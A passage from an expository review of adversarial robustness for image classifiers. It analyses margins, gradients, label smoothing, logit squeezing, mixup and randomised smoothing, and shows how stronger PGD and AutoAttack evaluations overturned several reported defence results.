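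and the easiest class to reach is the one for which this ratio is smallest. Shafahi and colleagues built their analysis of adversarial training on this estimate. For a two-class linear classifier it is exact. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove that the $L_\infty$ distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute score divided by the $L_1$ norm of the weights.

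A defence can enlarge the margin, shrink the gradients of the logits, or align those gradients so that any perturbation that lowers the correct logit also lowers the others.

Shafahi and colleagues checked the estimate by counting the test images for which $\varepsilon_L$ exceeded the budget and comparing this share with accuracy under FGSM:

| Network | Budget | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
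|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% |

The agreement in the last row is weak evidence for the prediction because FGSM relies on the same linear approximation. PGD with 20 steps reduced the same network's accuracy to 45.84%, nine points below the estimate. On MNIST the estimate is too low, and by a much larger margin. Adversarially trained MNIST networks also keep about 93% accuracy under 40-step PGD, so the weakness of FGSM cannot explain that gap. A more likely reason is that a budget of 0.3 takes the image well outside the region where the logits are linear. The ratio is useful for reasoning about defences, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy.

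### Rescaling the logits changes nothing

If an image has a margin of 10 and the margin's gradient has an $L_1$ norm of 500, the linear estimate of its distance to the decision boundary is 10/500 = 0.02, or about 5/255. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the margin to 1 and the gradient norm to 50, so the estimate is still 0.02. The actual distance is also unchanged, because rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundary, and the same adversarial examples exist before and after.

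The loss gradient, however, changes a lot. By the chain rule it is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - \tilde{y})$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' input gradients, and $p - \tilde{y}$ is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the target. An appendix to *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), a paper about attacks that reconstruct private inputs, uses this factorisation to explain why label smoothing keeps training gradients from vanishing early. With a hard label, the residual shrinks as the network grows confident, but smoothing the label leaves a residual even when the network is overconfident. Label smoothing changes only the target in the residual, so it does not directly limit $J$, which determines how fast the margin falls.

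With two classes and a hard label, the $L_1$ norm of the loss gradient is $(1-p_y)\|\nabla_x m\|_1$. This is about 0.023 for the network with a margin of 10 and about 13.4 for the one with a margin of 1, a difference of nearly 600 times, even though the two networks are equally robust. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, similarly warn that rescaling all the weights changes the cross-entropy loss without changing the decisions. Small loss gradients, like those that defensive distillation produced, are therefore poor evidence of robustness unless one also knows the margin.

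Recent theory on label smoothing does not fill this gap. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) shows that, for a sufficiently flexible model and data without conflicting labels, label smoothing explores the optimal solutions of an information bottleneck, a trade-off between keeping information about the label and discarding the rest of the input. In the experiments, smoothed networks became insensitive to factors that carried no information about the label. But these results describe a network's average behaviour on the data it is meant to model. An attacker can choose a pattern of pixel changes that almost never occurs in that data, so the average is weak evidence of how the network will respond to that pattern.

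### When gradients shrink more than margins

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller margins of adversarially trained networks to the cross-entropy loss, because the network makes more mistakes on perturbed images and the loss penalises mistakes less when the network is less certain. Robustness improves anyway, because the gradients shrink much more than the margins. The gradients of different logits also become slightly better aligned.

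In the MNIST tests, label smoothing alone reduced the gradients but shrank the margins so much that estimated robustness fell slightly, close to what pure rescaling would give. Gaussian noise alone widened the margins and reduced the gradients a little. Combining noise with label smoothing made the gradients much smaller and better aligned, and estimated robustness rose sharply. Logit squeezing with noise also reduced the gradients and widened the margins.

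Their explanation is that noise extends the effect of the regulariser to points just outside the region of natural images. A short calculation suggests a more specific mechanism, at least for two classes and locally linear logits. If $n$ is standard Gaussian noise, the margin at a noisy copy of the image is $m + \sigma\, n\cdot\nabla_x m$. Averaging the loss over the noise, to second order, gives

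$$\mathbb{E}_n\, L \approx L(m) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p_y(1-p_y)\,\|\nabla_x m\|_2^2$$

Noise therefore penalises the margin's gradient, with a strength that depends on the network's confidence. Under hard labels, the penalty can become negligible as the network grows more confident. At a margin of 10, the factor $p_y(1-p_y)$ is about 0.000045. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 3$, where the correct class has a probability of 0.75 and the factor is 0.19, about 4,000 times larger. Smoothing also keeps the margin near this value, so reducing the gradient further raises the ratio of the margin to its gradient.

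On this account, the benefit should disappear under a loss whose curvature does not depend on confidence. It does disappear in the simplest case, the linear least-squares model of Hanselle and colleagues, where adding label smoothing to Gaussian noise only rescales the noise-trained weights and so leaves the decision boundary the same as with noise alone. They still call the combination non-redundant, because neither method alone can generally produce those weights, and they caution that relations between methods in this model may not hold for other losses or for nonlinear predictors.

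The ratio at the clean image does not fully explain robustness, even when noise and smoothing work together. Shafahi and colleagues found that lower noise levels gave larger values of $\varepsilon_L$ and better results against FGSM, while higher levels gave better results against iterative attacks, which also use the gradient at points away from the starting image.

### Random directions and the worst direction

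Noise reaches the gradient only through an average over random directions, and an attacker picks the worst one. A linear model shows how far apart these are. Take a score $w\cdot x$ with $d$ inputs, and draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. The shift in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

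$$\varepsilon\|w\|_2 \approx \varepsilon s\sqrt{d}$$

If every pixel moves by the same amount with the worst sign, nothing cancels:

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \approx \varepsilon s\, d\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, or about 44 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. For noise to have the same typical effect on the score as a worst-case change of 8 on the 0–255 scale, it would need a standard deviation of roughly 350, which would obscure the image. Training with noise can therefore help only through the slope penalty, which makes the network less sensitive in general, and not by showing the network anything close to an adversarial example.

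Franceschi and colleagues prove a more general version, which compares the distance to the boundary with the amount of random noise needed to change the label with a given small probability. For uniform noise within an $L_\infty$ budget and randomly oriented weights, the ratio of noise to distance again grows with $\sqrt{d}$. This ratio depends on how evenly the classifier uses its inputs. If the classifier uses only one pixel, an attacker has no advantage over random noise, because the attacker cannot combine small changes to many pixels. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and its predictions matched measurements on VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. Most ImageNet pictures kept their label even after heavy rounding of the pixel values, for example to 3 bits. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015)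 gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs in which robustness to random noise is at least 15 times robustness to adversarial changes.

Standard ways of initialising a network create this gap between random and worst-case changes. They give each weight a variance of about one over the number of inputs, which keeps the response to random variation the same size however large the image is, but makes the response to a worst-case change grow with $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. They found the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Training against PGD weakened the growth and, at high enough strength, removed it.

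### Gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training

A penalty on the $L_1$ norm of the input gradient aims at the worst direction without a search. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small budgets, it amounts to the same thing as a simple form of adversarial training. To first order, an FGSM perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Suppose training gives equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version. The objective is then

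$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(L(x) + L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\Big) \approx L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

Training on the FGSM images alone doubles the weight of the penalty. The norm used in the penalty depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. Training against $L_2$ perturbations corresponds to a penalty on the $L_2$ norm of the gradient, which LeCun and a colleague proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation. Hanselle and colleagues derive a similar expression for linear least squares, where guarding against a small worst-case shift in the data distribution adds to the loss a norm of the weights multiplied by the average size of the errors. Random noise instead adds the squared $L_2$ norm of the weights, regardless of the size of the errors.

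Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found close agreement between trained networks with gradient penalties and adversarially trained ones, but at an attack budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, less than a sixth of 8/255. At larger budgets the approximation can fail because the loss is curved, even where the logits are not. The two networks from the rescaling example show how badly. With a budget of 8/255 and linear logits, a margin of 10 and a gradient norm of 500 give the following:

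- The first-order formula predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0007.
- The margin actually falls by 15.7, to −5.7, and the loss rises by about 5.7.

For the rescaled network, with a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 50, the predicted rise in loss is 0.42 and the actual rise is 0.70. The loss gradient gives a much more accurate estimate when the network is not too confident. Penalising that gradient also leaves a loophole, since a network can shrink it on correctly classified images simply by scaling up its logits.

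Curvature in the network itself causes another problem. To second order, a step of length $s$ in a given direction changes the loss by $as + \tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$, where $a$ is the slope of the loss in that direction and $c$ is its curvature. A gradient penalty pushes $a$ towards zero but does not constrain $c$, so the loss can be flat at the training image and steep a short distance away.

One-step adversarial training can fail in the same way. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to around 0% while accuracy under one-step attacks stays high (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*). Researchers have linked it to networks becoming less locally linear. Starting FGSM from a random point prevents it at moderate perturbation budgets, but larger budgets can require an explicit penalty on nonlinearity.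 Training with multi-step attacks tends to produce more locally linear networks. De Palma and colleagues measured a related property by computing outer bounds on the logits over all perturbations within the budget. The loss computed from these bounds fell as the number of attack steps in training increased. With 5 or 10 steps, it also fell as the training budget grew, but with a one-step method it rose.

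The first-order link therefore supports gradient penalties over distances where the loss stays close to linear. PGD training relies less on near-linearity because each step recomputes the gradient at the point the attack has reached.

### The mixup theorem

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem about mixup that explicitly involves adversarial loss in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*. It covers two-class problems with the logistic loss, where a single score $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other.

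Their proof first rewrites mixup as input noise. The loss is linear in the label, so a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog has the same average effect as a hard label that is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. After some rearrangement, each training image keeps its own label and moves part of the way towards another randomly chosen one. If the blending weight is uniform between 0 and 1, the average fraction of the distance moved, $\kappa$, is one third.

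Expanding the loss to second order in this move gives the ordinary loss plus terms for the slope and curvature of $f$. The slope term is easiest to see when the average image is the origin and the network has no constant terms, so that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$. For a correctly classified image it is

$$\kappa\,(1-p_y)\,|f(x)| = \kappa\,(1-p_y)\,\|\nabla f\|_2\,\|x\|_2\,|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$$

An attack with an $L_2$ radius of $r$ raises the loss, to first order, by $r(1-p_y)\|\nabla f\|_2$. The two expressions are equal when

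$$r = \kappa\,\|x\|_2\,|\cos(\nabla f, x)|$$

The theorem extends this comparison to the second-order terms. It shows that the quadratic approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as the quadratic approximation of the adversarial loss, at a radius of this form. Its assumptions are:

- The model classifies every training image correctly, or at least gives its score the right sign.
- Every training image has at least a certain length $\|x\|_2$, which the formula for the radius uses in place of each image's own length.
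- The model is linear, or is a network with $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$ and zero second derivatives at the training images.

ReLU networks without constant terms satisfy the last condition almost everywhere. However, their slope changes only at the boundaries between linear regions, and the approximation leaves out those changes.

The radius is the weak point. Since $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$, it can be rewritten as

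$$r = \kappa\,\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

This is one third of the $L_2$ margin-over-gradient estimate. In a linear model, a correctly classified training image withstands every perturbation of that size, whatever method produced the weights. The inequality also holds for any weights that fit the training set, whether or not mixup found them. It links a low mixup loss to a low adversarial loss within part of the existing distance to the boundary, but it does not show that mixup increases that distance.

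Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the radius depends on the trained weights. For logistic regression, they derive a lower bound on it that does not shrink as the dataset grows, if the possible solutions do not point in all directions. When they trained a small network on 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061, and several points had cosines above 0.8. If the smallest cosine were 0.061 on images whose pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differ from the average by 0.25, the radius with uniform blending would cover a change of about 1.3/255 per pixel.

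The theorem does not cover test images, more than two classes or large perturbations. Zhang and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step, and leave PGD to future work on combining mixup with adversarial training. Their robustness experiment used FGSM on photographs of house numbers.

Mixup does not even change the classifier in every model. In linear least squares, Hanselle and colleagues show that the mixup objective is

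$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-2c)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + 2c\,(\bar{y} - w\cdot\bar{x})^2$$

where $c$ is the average of $t(1-t)$ over the blending weights, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, and $w$ includes a constant term. The best ordinary solution already makes the last term zero, so mixup selects the same classifier and adds no robustness at all. With cross-entropy, or with a predictor that is nonlinear in the input, they construct datasets on which mixup does change the solution. Any benefit therefore depends on the loss, the model and the data.

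### Randomised smoothing

Noise training does support a worst-case guarantee if the classifier also uses noise when it makes predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define an averaged classifier $\bar{f}$, which returns the class that $f$ most often assigns to noisy copies of the input:

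$$\bar{f}(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ returns class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $\bar{f}$ returns $A$ for every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. If $p_A$ rises to 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

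The proof looks for the least favourable base classifier. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that assign class $A$ to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of class $A$ becomes

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

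With two classes, $A$ remains the majority class as long as this probability exceeds one half, or equivalently $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No other classifier with the same $p_A$ can do worse, so the bound requires no assumptions about linearity, smoothness or architecture. The bound is also tight, because for any perturbation larger than $R$, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

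The theorem holds however the base classifier was obtained, but the radius is useful only if $f$ recognises noisy images. A network that has seen only clean pictures has no particular reason to. Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise of the same strength during training, which helps to raise $p_A$. On ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| Guaranteed L2 radius | σ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the guarantee |
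|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The last column is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from a small sampling error, whereas accuracy under attack is not. The bound applies only to the averaged classifier. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual noise-trained defence, which predicts from a single pass of one clean image through the base network.

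Averaging requires far more computation at test time. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. At most 0.1% of the resulting guarantees should be wrong. Predicting without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain more often.

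The changes covered by the guarantee are also far smaller than the noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically moves it an $L_2$ distance of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 in the table's first row. That radius covers every change of up to about a third of an intensity level per value, on the 0–255 scale. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change about 24 times as much.

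## Tests with white-box iterative attacks

Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness for a voting classifier over short distances, but the evidence that label smoothing, logit squeezing, logit pairing and mixup provide robustness comes almost entirely from testing them against attacks. In early tests, networks with heavily smoothed labels or squeezed logits often kept more accuracy under attack than adversarially trained ones. Most of these results did not hold once researchers used attacks with larger steps, more steps or more starting points.

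### What a white-box test can settle

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which makes defences hard to compare. If network A keeps 50% accuracy under PGD and network B keeps 46%, A could still be less robust. Running a stronger attack on both helps, but every network loses some accuracy when the attack improves, so a nine-point drop for A is hard to interpret without knowing B's drop under the same attack. Every attack used on a defence should therefore also be run on an adversarially trained control, but several papers omit the control from their strongest tests.

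Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) test an MNIST network trained specifically to make such proofs possible. At a budget of 0.3, the network has a proved accuracy of 93.32%, and their attacks reduce its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. The figures in the table below have no such lower bound.

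Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) produced both sets of figures for clean logit pairing and for logit squeezing at budgets of 0.3 and 16/255 in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also produced the figures for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For ImageNet itself, the first figure is from Kannan and colleagues and the later one is from Engstrom and colleagues. Shafahi and colleagues tested logit squeezing with heavy noise, Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing, and Verma and colleagues tested manifold mixup. A start is one run of the attack from one initial point.

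| Defence | Dataset and ε | First result | Result under a stronger attack | Adversarially trained control, first → later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% (40 steps, 1 start) | 4.1% (200 steps, 10,000 starts) | 95.2% → 88.0% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% (40 steps, 1 start) | 5.0% (200 steps, 10,000 starts) | 95.2% → 88.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8% (10 steps, 1 start) | 0.0% (400 steps, 100 starts) | 16.0% → 6.7% |
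| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% (10 steps, 1 start) | 1.7% (400 steps, 100 starts) | 16.0% → 6.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, 16/255, targeted | 27.9% (up to 10 steps) | 0.6% (up to 1,000 steps, a different network) | 3.9% → no figure |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255, targeted | 31.8% (10 steps, 1 start) | 3.6% (400 steps, 100 starts) | 25.5% → 16.3% |
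| Logit squeezing, heavy noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.7% (20 steps, 1 start) | 40.9% (1,000 steps, 1 start) | 45.8% → no figure |
| Logit squeezing, heavy noise | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 30.9% (20 steps) | 26.0% (200 steps) | 17.1% → 16.5% (trained on two-step attacks) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.8% (20 steps, 1 start) | 0.15% (20 steps, 20 starts) | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| Manifold mixup | CIFAR-10, 8/255 for the control | 77.5% (FGSM) | No significant gain under PGD | 56.1% → 45.8% |

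### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues never released their networks for these two methods, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own from the published description, including the Gaussian noise. They tested each network on 1,000 random images. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps for PGD instead of keeping its usual settings.

On MNIST, the usual attack takes 40 steps and changes each pixel by 0.01 per step. A search over attack settings selected 200 steps of about 0.2, each covering almost two thirds of the perturbation budget. From one start, this attack reduced the accuracy of the squeezed network from 70.6% to 39.0% and that of the network with clean pairing from 62.4% to 29.1%. With 10,000 starts, their accuracies fell to 5.0% and 4.1%. The adversarially trained control fell only from 95.2% to 92.7% with one start and to 88.0% with 10,000.

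CIFAR-10 is a less favourable setting for the control, because the budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one and adversarial training kept only 6.7% accuracy. But logit squeezing went from 11 points ahead of adversarial training under the ten-step attack to 5 points behind it under the strongest attack.

A defence could have some practical value if breaking it took 10,000 starts of 200 steps, since that amounts to two million gradient computations per image, more than most attackers would run. However, a single start with larger steps, and five times as many of them, removed about half of the apparent robustness on MNIST. Once someone has found good settings for one network, others can also try them on similar networks.

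### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained control classified 3.9% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, while the network with adversarial logit pairing classified 27.9% correctly. These figures are for targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and tries to make the network choose it. The researchers preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one. Pairing helped much less on smaller datasets. Accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

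The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Together, these steps could move a pixel by at most 20/255, only slightly more than the budget of 16/255, so the attacks could do little to correct a bad start.

Engstrom and colleagues tested an ImageNet network from the official code release, using the evaluation script that came with it. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and put 98.6% in the class the attacker had chosen. Under untargeted attacks, its accuracy was 0.1%.

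Kannan and colleagues accepted this result for the released network, but said in private correspondence that the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. The two papers are consistent with this, since the original describes an Inception network and Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Strictly speaking, the 0.6% is therefore not an upper bound for the network that scored 27.9%.

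The reply gives little support to the original claim, though, because the 27.9% still comes from ten-step attacks and the released network shows that the method can produce a network with almost no robustness. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar weakness in a second released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. A control network trained on targeted adversarial examples kept 16.3%.

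The ImageNet control is also a weak point. Engstrom and colleagues compared the released network only with an ordinarily trained one. In their summary, they list 1.5% accuracy for adversarial training, but in the original paper that figure belongs to an earlier method and the adversarially trained control has 3.9%. That control may have been weaker than it needed to be, because it was trained on targeted attacks, which raise the score of one chosen wrong class rather than seek the largest possible loss. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that untargeted attacks would make better training examples, and Mosbach and colleagues confirmed this in additional experiments.

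### Pairing that kept some robustness

Adversarial logit pairing did better in the networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained themselves. On MNIST, the plain version, which uses adversarial images only in the pairing penalty, kept 88.9% accuracy against an attack with 10,000 starts, about the same as the 88.0% for full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7%, compared with 6.7% for full adversarial training and 7.3% for a network trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

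Clean logit pairing uses a similar penalty but no attack during training, and it kept only 4.1% accuracy on MNIST. The two networks also differed in penalty strength and the use of noise, but the most plausible reason for such a large gap is the search for harmful perturbations during the other network's training.

Pairing added little to adversarial training that was already strong. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of the training images were adversarial. When all were adversarial, it raised that accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The plain version's accuracy under attack was only 0.8%. With 1,000 test images, sampling error is about one percentage point for figures near 10% or 90%, so the smallest of these differences are not meaningful. Mosbach and colleagues warn that the gains may partly come from a loss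 surface that is harder to attack.

### What AutoAttack contains

Searching by hand for good attack settings is slow, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to do it thoroughly. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps.
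- **APGD with a rescaled margin loss** runs for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

APGD begins with a step of twice the budget to explore the allowed region, then reduces the step size to refine the result. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.

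The second attack maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $t$ is the target class and $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest logit. The numerator is the margin over the target class. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the loss stays the same. Cross-entropy lacks this property, and neither does the plain margin have it. This matters for confidence penalties because they change the scale of the logits so much.

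### The 2020 survey of defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, mostly at the budgets those papers had used. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. One MNIST network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks held up far better, with accuracy falling from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. None of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 lost more than five percentage points, and the best of them, which used additional training data, kept 59.53% accuracy. The most robust defences were mainly variations on adversarial training. Several newer methods that had reported better results than Mądry and colleagues turned out to be less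 robust.

The survey also shows that measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy loss and zero under APGD with the rescaled margin loss. The margin version was within 12 percentage points of the best of the four attacks on all 49 networks, while each of the other three was at least 59 points worse than the best on some network. Square Attack was usually weaker on colour images, but on all nine MNIST networks it gave lower accuracies than the original papers reported.

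A separate set of tests covered classifiers with a random component, including JEM, which trains one network as both a classifier and a generative model, partly on images sampled from the network itself. One version also adjusts each test image with ten random steps before classifying it. At 8/255, this version's reported accuracy was 47.6%, but its accuracy in these tests was 9.92%. At 4/255, its accuracy was 47.97%, compared with a reported 72.6%, and the version without the random steps kept 42.55%. If the test results at 4/255 are close to the true values, training on generated images can provide some robustness at small budgets. However, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% at 8/255.

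Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Leaderboards have followed this advice. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a leaderboard that covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's AutoAttack result beside its best known accuracy, which is lower if another attack has done better.

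### Logit squeezing with heavy noise

Shafahi and colleagues' results looked like the best case for replacing adversarial training. Their main CIFAR-10 example used a squeezing coefficient of 10 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 on the 0–255 scale. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 52.30% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 49.73% when the attack used the margin. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.84% and 46.90%. The squeezed network was about four points better on each network's worse result, and it was also more accurate on clean images (90.49% compared with 87.25%).

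Label smoothing performed worse in the same experiments. With a smoothing strength of 0.95 and the same noise, accuracy was 53.93% when the attack used cross-entropy but 40.68% when it used the margin loss, below the control. Another smoothed network, with more noise and longer training, fell from 46.82% to 19.27% after the same change of loss. Both networks would have ranked ahead of adversarial training if the evaluation had used only cross-entropy.

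One very odd entry in their results is a network with a smoothing strength of 0.9 that kept about 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 1–2% under FGSM. Both attacks had the same budget, so the FGSM result is the better upper bound on robust accuracy and the PGD figure is far too high. The run may have been faulty, since transferred attacks also reduced this network to 10% accuracy, the level of guessing.

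Shafahi and colleagues then strengthened the attack on their main example. Nine starts instead of one reduced accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86% under cross-entropy. With the margin loss and a single start, more steps did more damage:

- 20 steps: 49.73%
- 40 steps: 45.33%
- 100 steps: 42.36%
- 400 steps: 41.58%
- 1,000 steps: 40.94%

They acknowledge that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under attacks this strong. They report no 1,000-step result for the control, but Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which supports their assessment.

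The true robust accuracy may not be close to 40.94%, even though accuracy hardly changes after 100 steps. More steps from one start can only improve that one run, which may have settled at a poor local peak. Their test of multiple starts used only 20 steps, so they did not combine multiple starts with many steps, the two changes that most reduced accuracy in the networks of Mosbach and colleagues.

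The MNIST experiments give a more specific reason for doubt. Shafahi and colleagues trained one network with a squeezing coefficient of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, and it kept 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Mosbach and colleagues trained the same type of network with the same nominal settings, and it kept 70.6% under a 40-step attack before falling to 5.0%. The two networks were not identical, but it would be surprising if only one were robust. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is harder to judge by analogy, because its penalty was much stronger and its noise about twice as large as in Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which also used a smaller network and a larger budget.

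Even under the weaker attack, none of the regularisers matched adversarial training on MNIST. The best, label smoothing with noise, reached 83.60% after two million training iterations, compared with 93.20% for the adversarially trained control. Noise without a confidence penalty reached at most 13.68% under cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-100, after 160,000 training iterations, the squeezed network kept 26.00% accuracy under 200-step PGD, compared with 16.50% for the control. The control had trained on attacks of only two steps, which is a weak form of adversarial training. In the survey by Croce and Hein, two other adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks kept 33.02% and 20.57% under APGD with cross-entropy at the same budget. The first had been pre-trained on other data. The squeezed network's result falls between these two but may well be the least reliable of the three. Going from 7 to 200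 attack steps lowered its accuracy by 11 points, compared with fewer than 4 for the two-step control. Shafahi and colleagues report only cross-entropy attacks for this dataset, although attacks with the margin loss had lowered the accuracy of their main CIFAR-10 network more.

### Label smoothing without noise

Fu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing alone, at a strength of 0.9. It classified 94.74% of clean images correctly, and 74.83% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Their adversarially trained control scored 86.83% and 51.24%. Taken at face value, these results put label smoothing more than 20 points ahead of adversarial training under attack.

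The results of the ordinary attacks were already a warning sign. The smoothed network's accuracy was 67.17% under FGSM, 64.01% under ten steps of PGD, and 74.83% under twenty smaller steps. More computation should not make an attack weaker when the allowed perturbations are the same. The control's accuracy fell as expected, from 56.88% under FGSM to 52.32%, 51.24% and 51.14% under PGD with 10, 20 and 40 steps.

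Fu and colleagues then tried three better attacks:

| Attack at 8/255 | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different target class at each start (20 steps, 18 starts) | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| APGD with cross-entropy (100 steps) | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Starting points chosen to vary the network's outputs (20 steps, 20 starts) | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

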